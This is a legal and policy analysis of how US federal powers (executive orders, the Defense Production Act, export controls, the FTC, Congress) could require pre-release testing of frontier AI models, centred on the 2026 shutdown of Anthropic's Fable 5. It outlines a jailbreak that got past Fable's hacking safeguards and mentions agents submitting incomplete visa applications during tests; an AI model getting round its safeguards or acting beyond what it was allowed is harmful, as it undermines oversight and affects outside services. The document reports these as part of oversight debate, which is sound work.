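Anyone who had a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and power.

The order defined the models by their danger, such as whether they could make it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon. A developer can't know that before it has trained the model, so the order also set a temporary threshold based on computing power, which the Secretary could later change. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters and each word fragment in its training data. A model with one trillion parameters would therefore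 cross the threshold at about 17 trillion fragments:

6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The threshold for a computing cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a 10²⁶-operation training run would take just under 12 days, although real clusters run well below their maximum.

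The order relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for a plan to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. So the order cited an act of Congress for each of these duties on companies.

BIS ran a pilot survey in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. A company would have had to notify BIS every quarter if it was training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to do so within six months. The reporting requirement also covered large computing clusters. BIS would then have sent the company questions about its security and test results, with 30 days to answer. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies were over the thresholds.

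Critics, including business groups and Republican politicians, argued that Biden was misusing the DPA. They said Congress had passed it to get tanks and medicines made in an emergency, while the order used it to supervise commercial software in peacetime. BIS replied, in effect, that the armed forces were coming to depend on AI, so the government needed to know whether American developers could supply models that were safe and hard to attack. This argument is reasonable for questions about security and reliability, but weaker for whether a chatbot might help a criminal, which has little to do with military supply.

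Some critics also worried that hackers would target a government office that held every developer's plans. Section 705 restricts the disclosure of confidential information, but that wouldn't prevent hackers from stealing it.

Another objection was that computing power is a poor measure of danger. A developer with a more efficient method might build an equally dangerous model below the threshold, and a model above it might be harmless. But a company can calculate computing power before training begins, which makes it a workable trigger for a report.

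President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and BIS never finished its rule. The reporting programme had lasted less than 15 months. Section 705 didn't change, so a later president could revive the programme with a new order.

### Why a report is less than a test

Even the finished rule would not have required companies to submit models. They would have sent BIS a written account of tests they had designed and run themselves. Until NIST issued guidance on red-team testing, Biden's order required the results of certain tests that a company "has conducted", so a developer that had never checked whether its model could help make a biological weapon would have had no result to report.

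NIST also didn't hold the compulsory power. In his order, Biden told NIST to write the testing guidance and the Secretary of Commerce to require the reports, a job the Secretary delegated to BIS. NIST's guidance would have influenced what developers tested, but NIST couldn't have demanded a missing report or punished a developer for a false one.

### Trump's voluntary framework

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which covers frontier models. Its many commands are all addressed to officials. For example, the Secretary of Homeland Security "shall" issue binding directives on the security of civilian agencies' computers, but developers "would be able to" take part in a framework for testing their models.

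The order made the Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly responsible for designing the framework. They had to consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST, so NIST has an advisory role.

The framework applies to "covered frontier models", whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that the agencies set through classified tests. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and others. Because the threshold is secret, developers can't work out for themselves whether they have passed it, as they could with Biden's. In *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, the law firm Latham & Watkins advised developers of models with significant cyber capabilities to expect to have to ask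 the government whether their models are covered.

The threshold also concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify.

Once a model qualifies, its developer can give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Many reports described this window incorrectly. California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*, for example, described a review "30 days before a full public release". Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) described it correctly.

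Counting the 30 days back from the first release to partners, as the order does, can give the government access months earlier than counting back from the public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a few banks and power companies on 1 March 2027, so that they can fix their weaknesses, and to release it to the public on 1 June. Under the order, government access could begin on 30 January. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release, access would begin on 2 May, two months after the banks got the model. This kind of staged launch is realistic, since Anthropic released its Mythos model to selected partners first in April 2026.

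Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the order's terms. Latham & Watkins pointed out that the order doesn't define "other trusted partners". If a developer goes straight to a public launch, it is unclear what date the 30 days would be counted back from.

In return for access, the order promises developers "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, along with limits on how the government uses the model and safeguards against theft by government employees. But by its own terms, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. If an official leaked a model, the developer would have to rely on a contract or another law.

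Section 3(c) bars reading the order's testing provisions as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Preclearance means a developer needs the government's approval before release. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, explained the clause as a response to industry's fear that the order could become a system of compulsory vetting (*Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*).

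The clause only limits how officials can read that section of the order. It doesn't affect any powers they have under other laws, and it doesn't mention requiring companies to submit models for testing without making them wait for approval. The President could therefore still try to impose such a requirement under the DPA, and he could replace the clause with a new order at any time.

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
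|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce could revise the threshold | The director of the NSA |
| What developers provide | Reports, including their own test results | Access to the model |
| Must they take part? | Yes, under the DPA | No |
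| NIST's role | Writing guidance on tests | Advising on the framework |

Neither Biden nor Trump signed an order requiring developers to submit a model. Biden required developers to hand over information, but not the models themselves. Trump's framework covers the models, but developers can refuse to submit them.

### The draft Trump dropped

Trump may have come close to making testing mandatory. He planned to sign an earlier draft of his executive order on 21 May 2026, but cancelled the ceremony because he feared that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". The Next Web reported that this draft would have set a mandatory 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* said he reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former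 AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives.

If The Next Web described the draft correctly, the order would have needed a statute to support it, and it isn't clear which one the drafters had in mind. Officials were evidently considering the question. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that a list of withheld government records includes a draft order on AI security, dated 24 May, with a discussion of legal authorities.

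### A framework the public can't read

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the framework, so it was due by 1 August. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, an official confirmed soon afterwards that the framework was complete and that the White House would discuss it with companies, but gave no details.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued BIS and three other government bodies in federal court in Washington over what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime", as Berg (2026) reported in *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. The group argued that the public needed to know the terms because the government could influence which models developers released and who could use them, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued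 amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A White House spokesperson replied that the government wouldn't necessarily broadcast material to everyone just because it was unclassified.

In September the two sides agreed to narrow the request. It still covered the text of the framework, the identity of the trusted partners and any records that identified the framework's legal authority. Bot Mutiny reported that on 30 October the government said it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none of them. The records include a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal.

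The government cited exemptions for classified information, information that another statute keeps secret, and internal or privileged communications to justify withholding the framework. The last looks the weakest, because courts generally don't let an agency use it to hide rules it applies to outsiders. But if the framework is properly classified, the government can withhold it on that ground alone.

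The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, but it is harder to see why the public can't know how long a review lasts or what a company promises when it joins. Without the text, outsiders can't check whether the framework is as voluntary in practice as the order requires.

### What the accord and the task force have changed

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House accord, which he called "morally binding". The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

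Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. The companies committed to hiring auditors by the end of the year and having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then, CNA reported. They agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026).

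An auditor might test unreleased models, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) noted that developers can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them, and that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the accord. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role was left for government testing if companies were also being encouraged to hire their own evaluators.

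Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads this task force with three other officials. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started its 120-day work period, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. If it keeps to that schedule, it will finish around 12 February 2027.

The task force has focused on incidents. Clayton said it was considering mandatory reporting after Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force's leaders also warned companies that they wouldn't tolerate "delayed notification". But Stan, citing a White House account relayed by Bloomberg, reported that participants didn't discuss new laws or rules at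 the first meeting.

A duty to report incidents would be useful, but it would apply only after something had gone wrong, and it would need a legal basis. The task force is to recommend improvements "under existing authorities", according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026), and its charter reportedly also lets it consider legislation. If it wanted to require reports without waiting for Congress, section 705 of the Defense Production Act would be an obvious candidate, even though Trump revoked the order in which Biden had used it.

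By early December, neither the accord nor the task force had publicly created a duty to submit a model for testing.

### How far could the DPA stretch?

A president who wanted compulsory testing could start with the inspection power in section 705. The section covers "property" as well as records, and an unreleased model is a company's property. Government lawyers could argue that inspecting software means running it, just as inspecting an engine may mean starting it. The President could delegate the power to the Secretary of Commerce, who could have CAISI's staff at NIST run compulsory tests under that authority.

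The argument is strongest for models that the armed forces use or plan to use, because the government has a defence interest in whether they are reliable and whether an enemy could sabotage them. The act's definition of national defence also includes protecting critical infrastructure, which supports the argument for testing cyber capabilities, such as whether a model can break into power grids.

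The main difficulty is that an inspection must serve the administration or enforcement of the Defense Production Act. The act helps the government obtain what it needs for defence, and it contains no safety standard for AI that an inspector could enforce. If section 705 let the government inspect any product that might harm infrastructure, the government could test almost any software, chemical or vehicle before sale. A court would probably doubt that Congress meant to grant such a broad power in a section on gathering information.

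The Supreme Court has recently been sceptical of similar claims. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), it held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act didn't authorise the President to impose tariffs, although the act lets him "regulate" imports in an emergency. Supporters of compulsory testing could answer that section 705 explicitly mentions inspections, whereas the emergency act never mentions tariffs. That difference is real, but it doesn't settle what inspections may be used for.

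The President could instead use the DPA's power over contracts. The act covers services as well as goods, so he could order access to a model as a service for national defence and require the developer to put the government ahead of other customers. The government would pay for this access. But under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and a developer could say that it doesn't yet supply an unreleased model. That argument would be weaker once the developer had given the model to trusted partners.

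Neither approach would easily let the government block a release. The President can use the act's priority and allocation powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defence. It is hard to call a model scarce when its developer can copy it at almost no cost.

The DPA could also support testing without compulsion. Section 708 lets the government organise voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Developers could use such an agreement to promise one another not to launch models before testing was complete. This would reduce the fear of losing customers to a rival that skips the tests, though a company could still decline to join.

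A developer might comply with a legally doubtful DPA order rather than fight the government, which is also a customer and can make trouble for it in other ways. No developer appears to have challenged Biden's reporting requirement in court. An order to hand over an unreleased model would be far more intrusive, so a developer would be more likely to sue.

A testing programme under the DPA would also be fragile. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, and a new president could end the programme on his first day, as Trump ended Biden's.

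## Which other federal powers can reach an AI model?

In June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Department caused Anthropic to switch off its two newest models. The department acted under export-control law, which BIS administers, and did not use the Defense Production Act or issue a new regulation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also order AI developers to answer questions, congressional committees can subpoena them, and the Pentagon can exclude them from defence work. Congress designed none of these powers for testing models, but a developer that fears them may agree to tests it could otherwise refuse.

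### How two models went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that both share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners received it, for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards meant to block dangerous requests about hacking.

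Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and notified the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

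On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without describing it, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models. Anthropic left them running.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred access by foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

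The government and Anthropic disagree about who was unreasonable that day. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the government's request, and that senior officials called the controls a last resort. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned launch and that nobody had objected. Both accounts may be true, since officials could have changed their minds after hearing from Amazon.

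Access returned in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees, but he kept the controls on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

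### What Anthropic disputed

Lutnick's formal reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was the jailbreak. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts Sacks's claim that it unlocked the "operability of a cyber weapon".

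Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found them too. In one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models named in Anthropic's account of that test could do the same.

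Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the model the kind of questions network defenders normally ask. An administration official told Axios that other models didn't pose the same threat because they did not reach Mythos's level.

If Anthropic's tests are right, this jailbreak was a poor reason to single out Fable. The official's better argument was that a more powerful jailbreak later might unlock abilities that GPT-5.5 doesn't have, because Fable contains the same underlying model as Mythos. Anthropic conceded on 12 June that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It also argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release anything.

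### How an export-control letter works

BIS mostly controls exports through published rules that apply to every company. It can also require a single company to get a licence for particular transfers by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect at once, without a period for public comment. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never before used one on an AI model.

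The process has four steps:

1. BIS tells the company which item and which transfers need a licence. Lutnick's letter covered the transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).
2. The company stops those transfers. If it wants to resume them, it applies for a licence through a BIS website.
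3. BIS grants the licence, refuses it or attaches conditions.
4. If the company makes a transfer without a licence, it risks civil and criminal penalties. A person who breaks export-control law wilfully can go to prison for up to 20 years.

The letter applied to people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If an American company releases controlled technology to a French citizen in California, the law treats this as an export to France. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents, but it covers many of the researchers AI companies employ on temporary visas.

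An export-control letter can stop a company from transferring a model, but its terms don't require the company to submit the model for testing. If Anthropic had been willing to lose the revenue, it could have complied by leaving both models switched off indefinitely, and CAISI would have had no right under the letter to examine them.

BIS could get closer to compulsory testing by refusing to license a model until CAISI had tested it. It could even send its letter before the model's release, which would cause immediate trouble if foreign nationals were helping to build it. The developer could still avoid the test by confining the model to Americans and permanent residents, but few companies with customers around the world would choose that.

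Officials enforcing export-control law can also demand records and other information. They could probably obtain a developer's own test results this way if the results were relevant to a possible violation. Demanding the model itself would require a much bolder reading of the law.

### Did the law cover access to a model?

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows BIS to require a licence where there is "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" military intelligence in certain countries. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code directs the Secretary to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, including by "informing a person that a license is required for export".

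Neither provision fits the letter well. The regulation concerns military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick's order also covered a hospital in Norway. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that public reports about the models' hacking abilities gave some factual basis for concern about foreign spies. But the law firm found no precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreign person worldwide.

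The statute covers technology that the government has identified through an interagency process with a notice and comment period. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Republican and two Democratic House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, on what basis he could skip it.

Using a model over the internet may not even count as an export. When a student in Toronto asks Fable a question, the model stays on a server and the student receives only the answer. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on the BIS website in June. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which it would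 have had less reason to do if BIS already had that power.

The department could argue that access gives away the technology indirectly through distillation, in which a rival sends a model a vast number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. That is also possible with enough effort, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover releasing the running version.

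Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and called the legal framework "facially plausible". He separates three things the government might control. A model's weights are the clearest case, because whoever has them can run a copy. But a control on weights wouldn't affect ordinary users, who never receive them. Some dangerous answers, such as instructions for building a cyberattack tool, might count as controlled information. A ban on all foreign access is the hardest to defend, since it also stops harmless answers, and the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate those from dangerous ones.

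Lutnick's June letter seems to have gone further than the law allows. Its order applied to the models as a whole and didn't identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

No court decided the matter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Congress has also made future challenges harder by exempting export-control decisions from the law that usually lets courts overturn an agency's unreasonable decisions. A challenger would have to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and judges hesitate to find either when the government cites national security.

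### Did the order lead to testing anyway?

CAISI tested Fable's safeguards before Lutnick lifted the controls. While the model was offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The new classifier didn't exist when the order arrived, so CAISI must have tested it between 12 and 30 June.

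Anthropic had a strong incentive to publicise a favourable verdict, so its account deserves some caution. If the account is accurate, the verdict is awkward for the Commerce Department, because one part of it thought the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, while the department's head had treated the product they protected as a threat to national security.

The testing came about through negotiation. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and it already had an agreement with CAISI. Lutnick nevertheless described the outcome as a regulator would, writing that the department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Four weeks earlier, Trump's executive order had said that its testing provisions should not be read as authorizing a licensing requirement.

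According to DW, Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. In its public list of commitments, Anthropic promised "expanded early access" before broad release to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised the government's evaluators computing power for their tests and technical staff to work alongside them.

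Commerce kept the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments", according to the letter quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic therefore faced a penalty for not cooperating, which the earlier testing agreements don't appear to have included. Lutnick didn't list early access among the company's three commitments, but an official could easily describe a refusal to provide it as a failure to cooperate on protocols for future models.

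### What the FTC, Congress and the Pentagon can obtain

Under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the FTC, which protects consumers and competition, can order companies to answer specific questions in writing, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies that offer companion chatbots to explain, among other things, how they tested for harm to children. It also began an inquiry into AI companies in 2026. The FTC could use a section 6(b) order to ask a developer which dangerous capabilities it tested for, what it found and which weaknesses it left in place at launch.

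The FTC would learn from written answers only what the developer had chosen to look for. If the commission is investigating a possible violation, it can also demand documents, testimony and "tangible things", and its lawyers might argue that a copy of a model qualifies as one. But the commission polices unfair or deceptive practices, and a developer is unlikely to have deceived customers about a model it hasn't yet offered them. The FTC is therefore better placed to check a company's claims about a released model than to test an unreleased one.

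The Federal Trade Commission can require more of a company that has already broken the law. Its settlements on privacy and data security often require a business to pay for regular outside assessments, sometimes for 20 years. A similar settlement with an AI developer could require tests of its future models, but would bind only that developer.

Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses if they have a valid legislative purpose, which a committee drafting a law on AI testing could easily show. It could obtain internal test reports and executives' messages about whether to delay a launch, and it could question engineers under oath. Someone who defies a subpoena can go to prison for up to a year, although the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. A committee can also try to enforce a subpoena through a civil suit, but the model may no longer be among the most advanced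 by the time the suit ends.

House and Senate rules let committees demand papers, records and documents. A committee might stretch those words to cover a model's weights, but it has no laboratory to run them in and would need help from an agency such as NIST. Developers would resist strongly, because a committee can publish what it obtains.

Most congressional requests have no legal force. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asked for the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind his decision and gave him until 26 June to answer. But they were asking as individuals, and a subpoena normally needs the approval of a committee's chair or a majority of its members.

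The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk stops the military from using the company's models, and stops contractors from using them in work for the Pentagon. The designation grew out of a dispute in which Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, while the military insisted on "any lawful purpose". According to Herrera and Nolan, the government had never before given the label to an American business.

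Congress wrote one of the laws behind the designation to keep out suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Anthropic argued in court that the government was punishing it for its views on how the military should use AI. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found this likely and temporarily blocked the measures before her. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different statute. In June Anthropic was still fighting the designation, which Rozenshtein called "legally dubious".

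A designation can only serve as a threat, because it gives officials no information about a model. If anything, they learn less once they stop using the company's products.

| Power | What the government can obtain | What a company risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | A halt to specified transfers | Civil and criminal penalties |
| FTC orders | Written answers; in an investigation, also documents, testimony and possibly objects | A court order, and daily penalties for a missing report |
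| Congressional subpoena | Documents and testimony | Prosecution for contempt or a civil suit |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | The company's exclusion from defence work | Nothing further, since the designation is itself the penalty |

### Is testing voluntary if Commerce can restrict the product?

CAISI and BIS both answer to the Secretary of Commerce. When CAISI asks a developer for an unreleased model, the developer knows that the same Secretary forced Fable off the market. Someone familiar with the matter told Axios, "This is a de-facto licensing regime," and predicted that companies would not defy the White House.

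OpenAI's behaviour supports that prediction. Two weeks after the Fable order, it released its new GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. The government didn't need to send an export-control letter. OpenAI said publicly that it didn't believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", according to Gold.

The Supreme Court has considered this kind of informal pressure mainly in cases about speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission wrote to book distributors about titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission couldn't ban books or punish distributors, but it reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, and a police officer visited to ask what they had done. The Court ruled that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the distributors were legally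 free to ignore the letters.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a regulator with real powers. Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator when a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that she then told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. She also urged insurers and banks in public letters to reconsider their ties to the NRA. The justices ruled unanimously that the NRA had a plausible First Amendment claim. An official may criticise a group and urge others to shun it, but she may not threaten to use her powers against them in order to suppress the group's speech.

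The Court considered the official's tone, whether she had regulatory authority, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether she mentioned adverse consequences to separate persuasion from coercion. Suppose a CAISI scientist sends a developer a friendly email asking for four weeks with a new model. This looks like persuasion, because the scientist has no power over the developer and mentions no penalty. If Lutnick instead called the developer's chief executive, made the same request and asked how many of the company's engineers are foreign nationals, a court could reasonably interpret that as a threat.

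But *Vullo* still allows some government pressure on companies. The NRA had to claim that Vullo was trying to suppress its advocacy. When officials ask to test a model for hacking skills, they are seeking access to a product, and the developer can still say what it likes. To rely on *Vullo*, the developer would probably have to show that officials wanted to punish it for its opinions or control what its model told people. If it based its claim on the model's answers, it would also have to persuade the court that those answers are protected speech.

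Anthropic would have a better claim than most companies because it had quarrelled publicly with the administration. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. But Sacks denied that the order was related to that dispute, and Amazon's report gave the government a separate reason to act.

A developer would also have to prove that the threat made it cooperate. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), users claimed that social media companies had removed their posts because of pressure from the Biden administration. They lost because they couldn't show that the companies had acted on the government's wishes rather than their own policies. OpenAI and Anthropic would have the same difficulty, since both had agreed to testing in 2024.

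Contract law offers a developer a little more help outside speech cases. A party can sometimes escape an agreement it signed under duress, meaning an improper threat that left it no reasonable alternative. A threat to use a legal power in good faith usually isn't improper, so the developer's claim would depend largely on whether the Commerce Department had the power it threatened to use. Even a successful claim would gain the developer little if it could already end the agreement on short notice.

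Supporters of voluntary testing can fairly reply that the government always has some power over the companies it deals with. If that alone made an agreement coercive, no agreement between the government and a drug company or airline could be voluntary. The timing also supports their view, because all five of CAISI's announced partners signed before the Fable order. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but asks for a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

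These replies work well for the 2024 agreements but less well for the commitments Anthropic made in June 2026, when its two newest models were offline and only Lutnick could restore them. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion in its lawsuit, argues that the threat of criminal penalties makes the voluntary framework "coercive in practice". The firm had a client's interest to defend, but its description seems accurate for those commitments. Lutnick hardly hid the pressure. In September he said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked," and "They're back on the right side," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

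Such pressure might get CAISI more models to test, but it is an unreliable substitute for a legal duty. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, warned of "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", as CyberScoop reported. A developer with no foreign staff or customers has little to fear from an export-control letter. Even Anthropic can't predict the consequences of refusing, because Lutnick's letter of 30 June sets no criteria for restoring the controls and provides for no hearing or appeal if he restores them.

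## What would a law requiring testing have to contain?

Congress could replace the kind of pressure that Commerce Secretary Lutnick put on Anthropic in June with a defined duty to submit models for testing. The law would have to specify which developers it covers, what access they must give and to whom. It would also need a time limit, consequences for a bad result, a penalty for not complying and a way to challenge the government's decision.

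### Where the bills stand

The American AI Security Act comes closest to compulsory pre-deployment testing. It would require developers to give the NSA access to their most powerful models before release, MeriTalk reported. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 10 November 2026, and it went to the committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence. When Trump signed his voluntary framework in June, Gottheimer objected that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

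A larger package began in June as a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. As a single bill, the 269-page draft would have gone to as many as eight committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. The House Science Committee approved eleven of the resulting bills in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

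On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the package's safety rules as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. It relies on private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. He suggested that the House could vote on a recombined package in December.

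None of these proposals had become law by early December. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that both chambers haven't passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Gottheimer introduced his bill with less than eight weeks left, and a week later he was discussing what the next Congress might do.

### Which developers would the law cover?

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers by computing power and money. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and any later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The developer's finances over the previous three years determine the rest of its duties:

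| Developer of a frontier model | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety plan and hire an auditor each year to check compliance |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan is good enough |

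These criteria are easy to apply, but they measure the size of the company better than the danger of its model. A well-funded start-up could train a model as capable as any on the market and not need outside verification because its sales were too low. The bill also lets Commerce raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods allowed someone to build an equally dangerous model with a third of the computing power, none of the act would apply to the developer until Congress amended it.

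A threshold based on the dollar value of computing power has a similar weakness, because a model of a given capability could fall below it as computing gets cheaper. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power. The developer would also need at least $500 million in annual revenue from them, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*.

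A law could instead define the models it covers by what they can do, as Trump's voluntary framework does, but then someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law applies to it. The law should probably use computing power to decide who must notify the government, and then let the testers drop models that turn out to be harmless.

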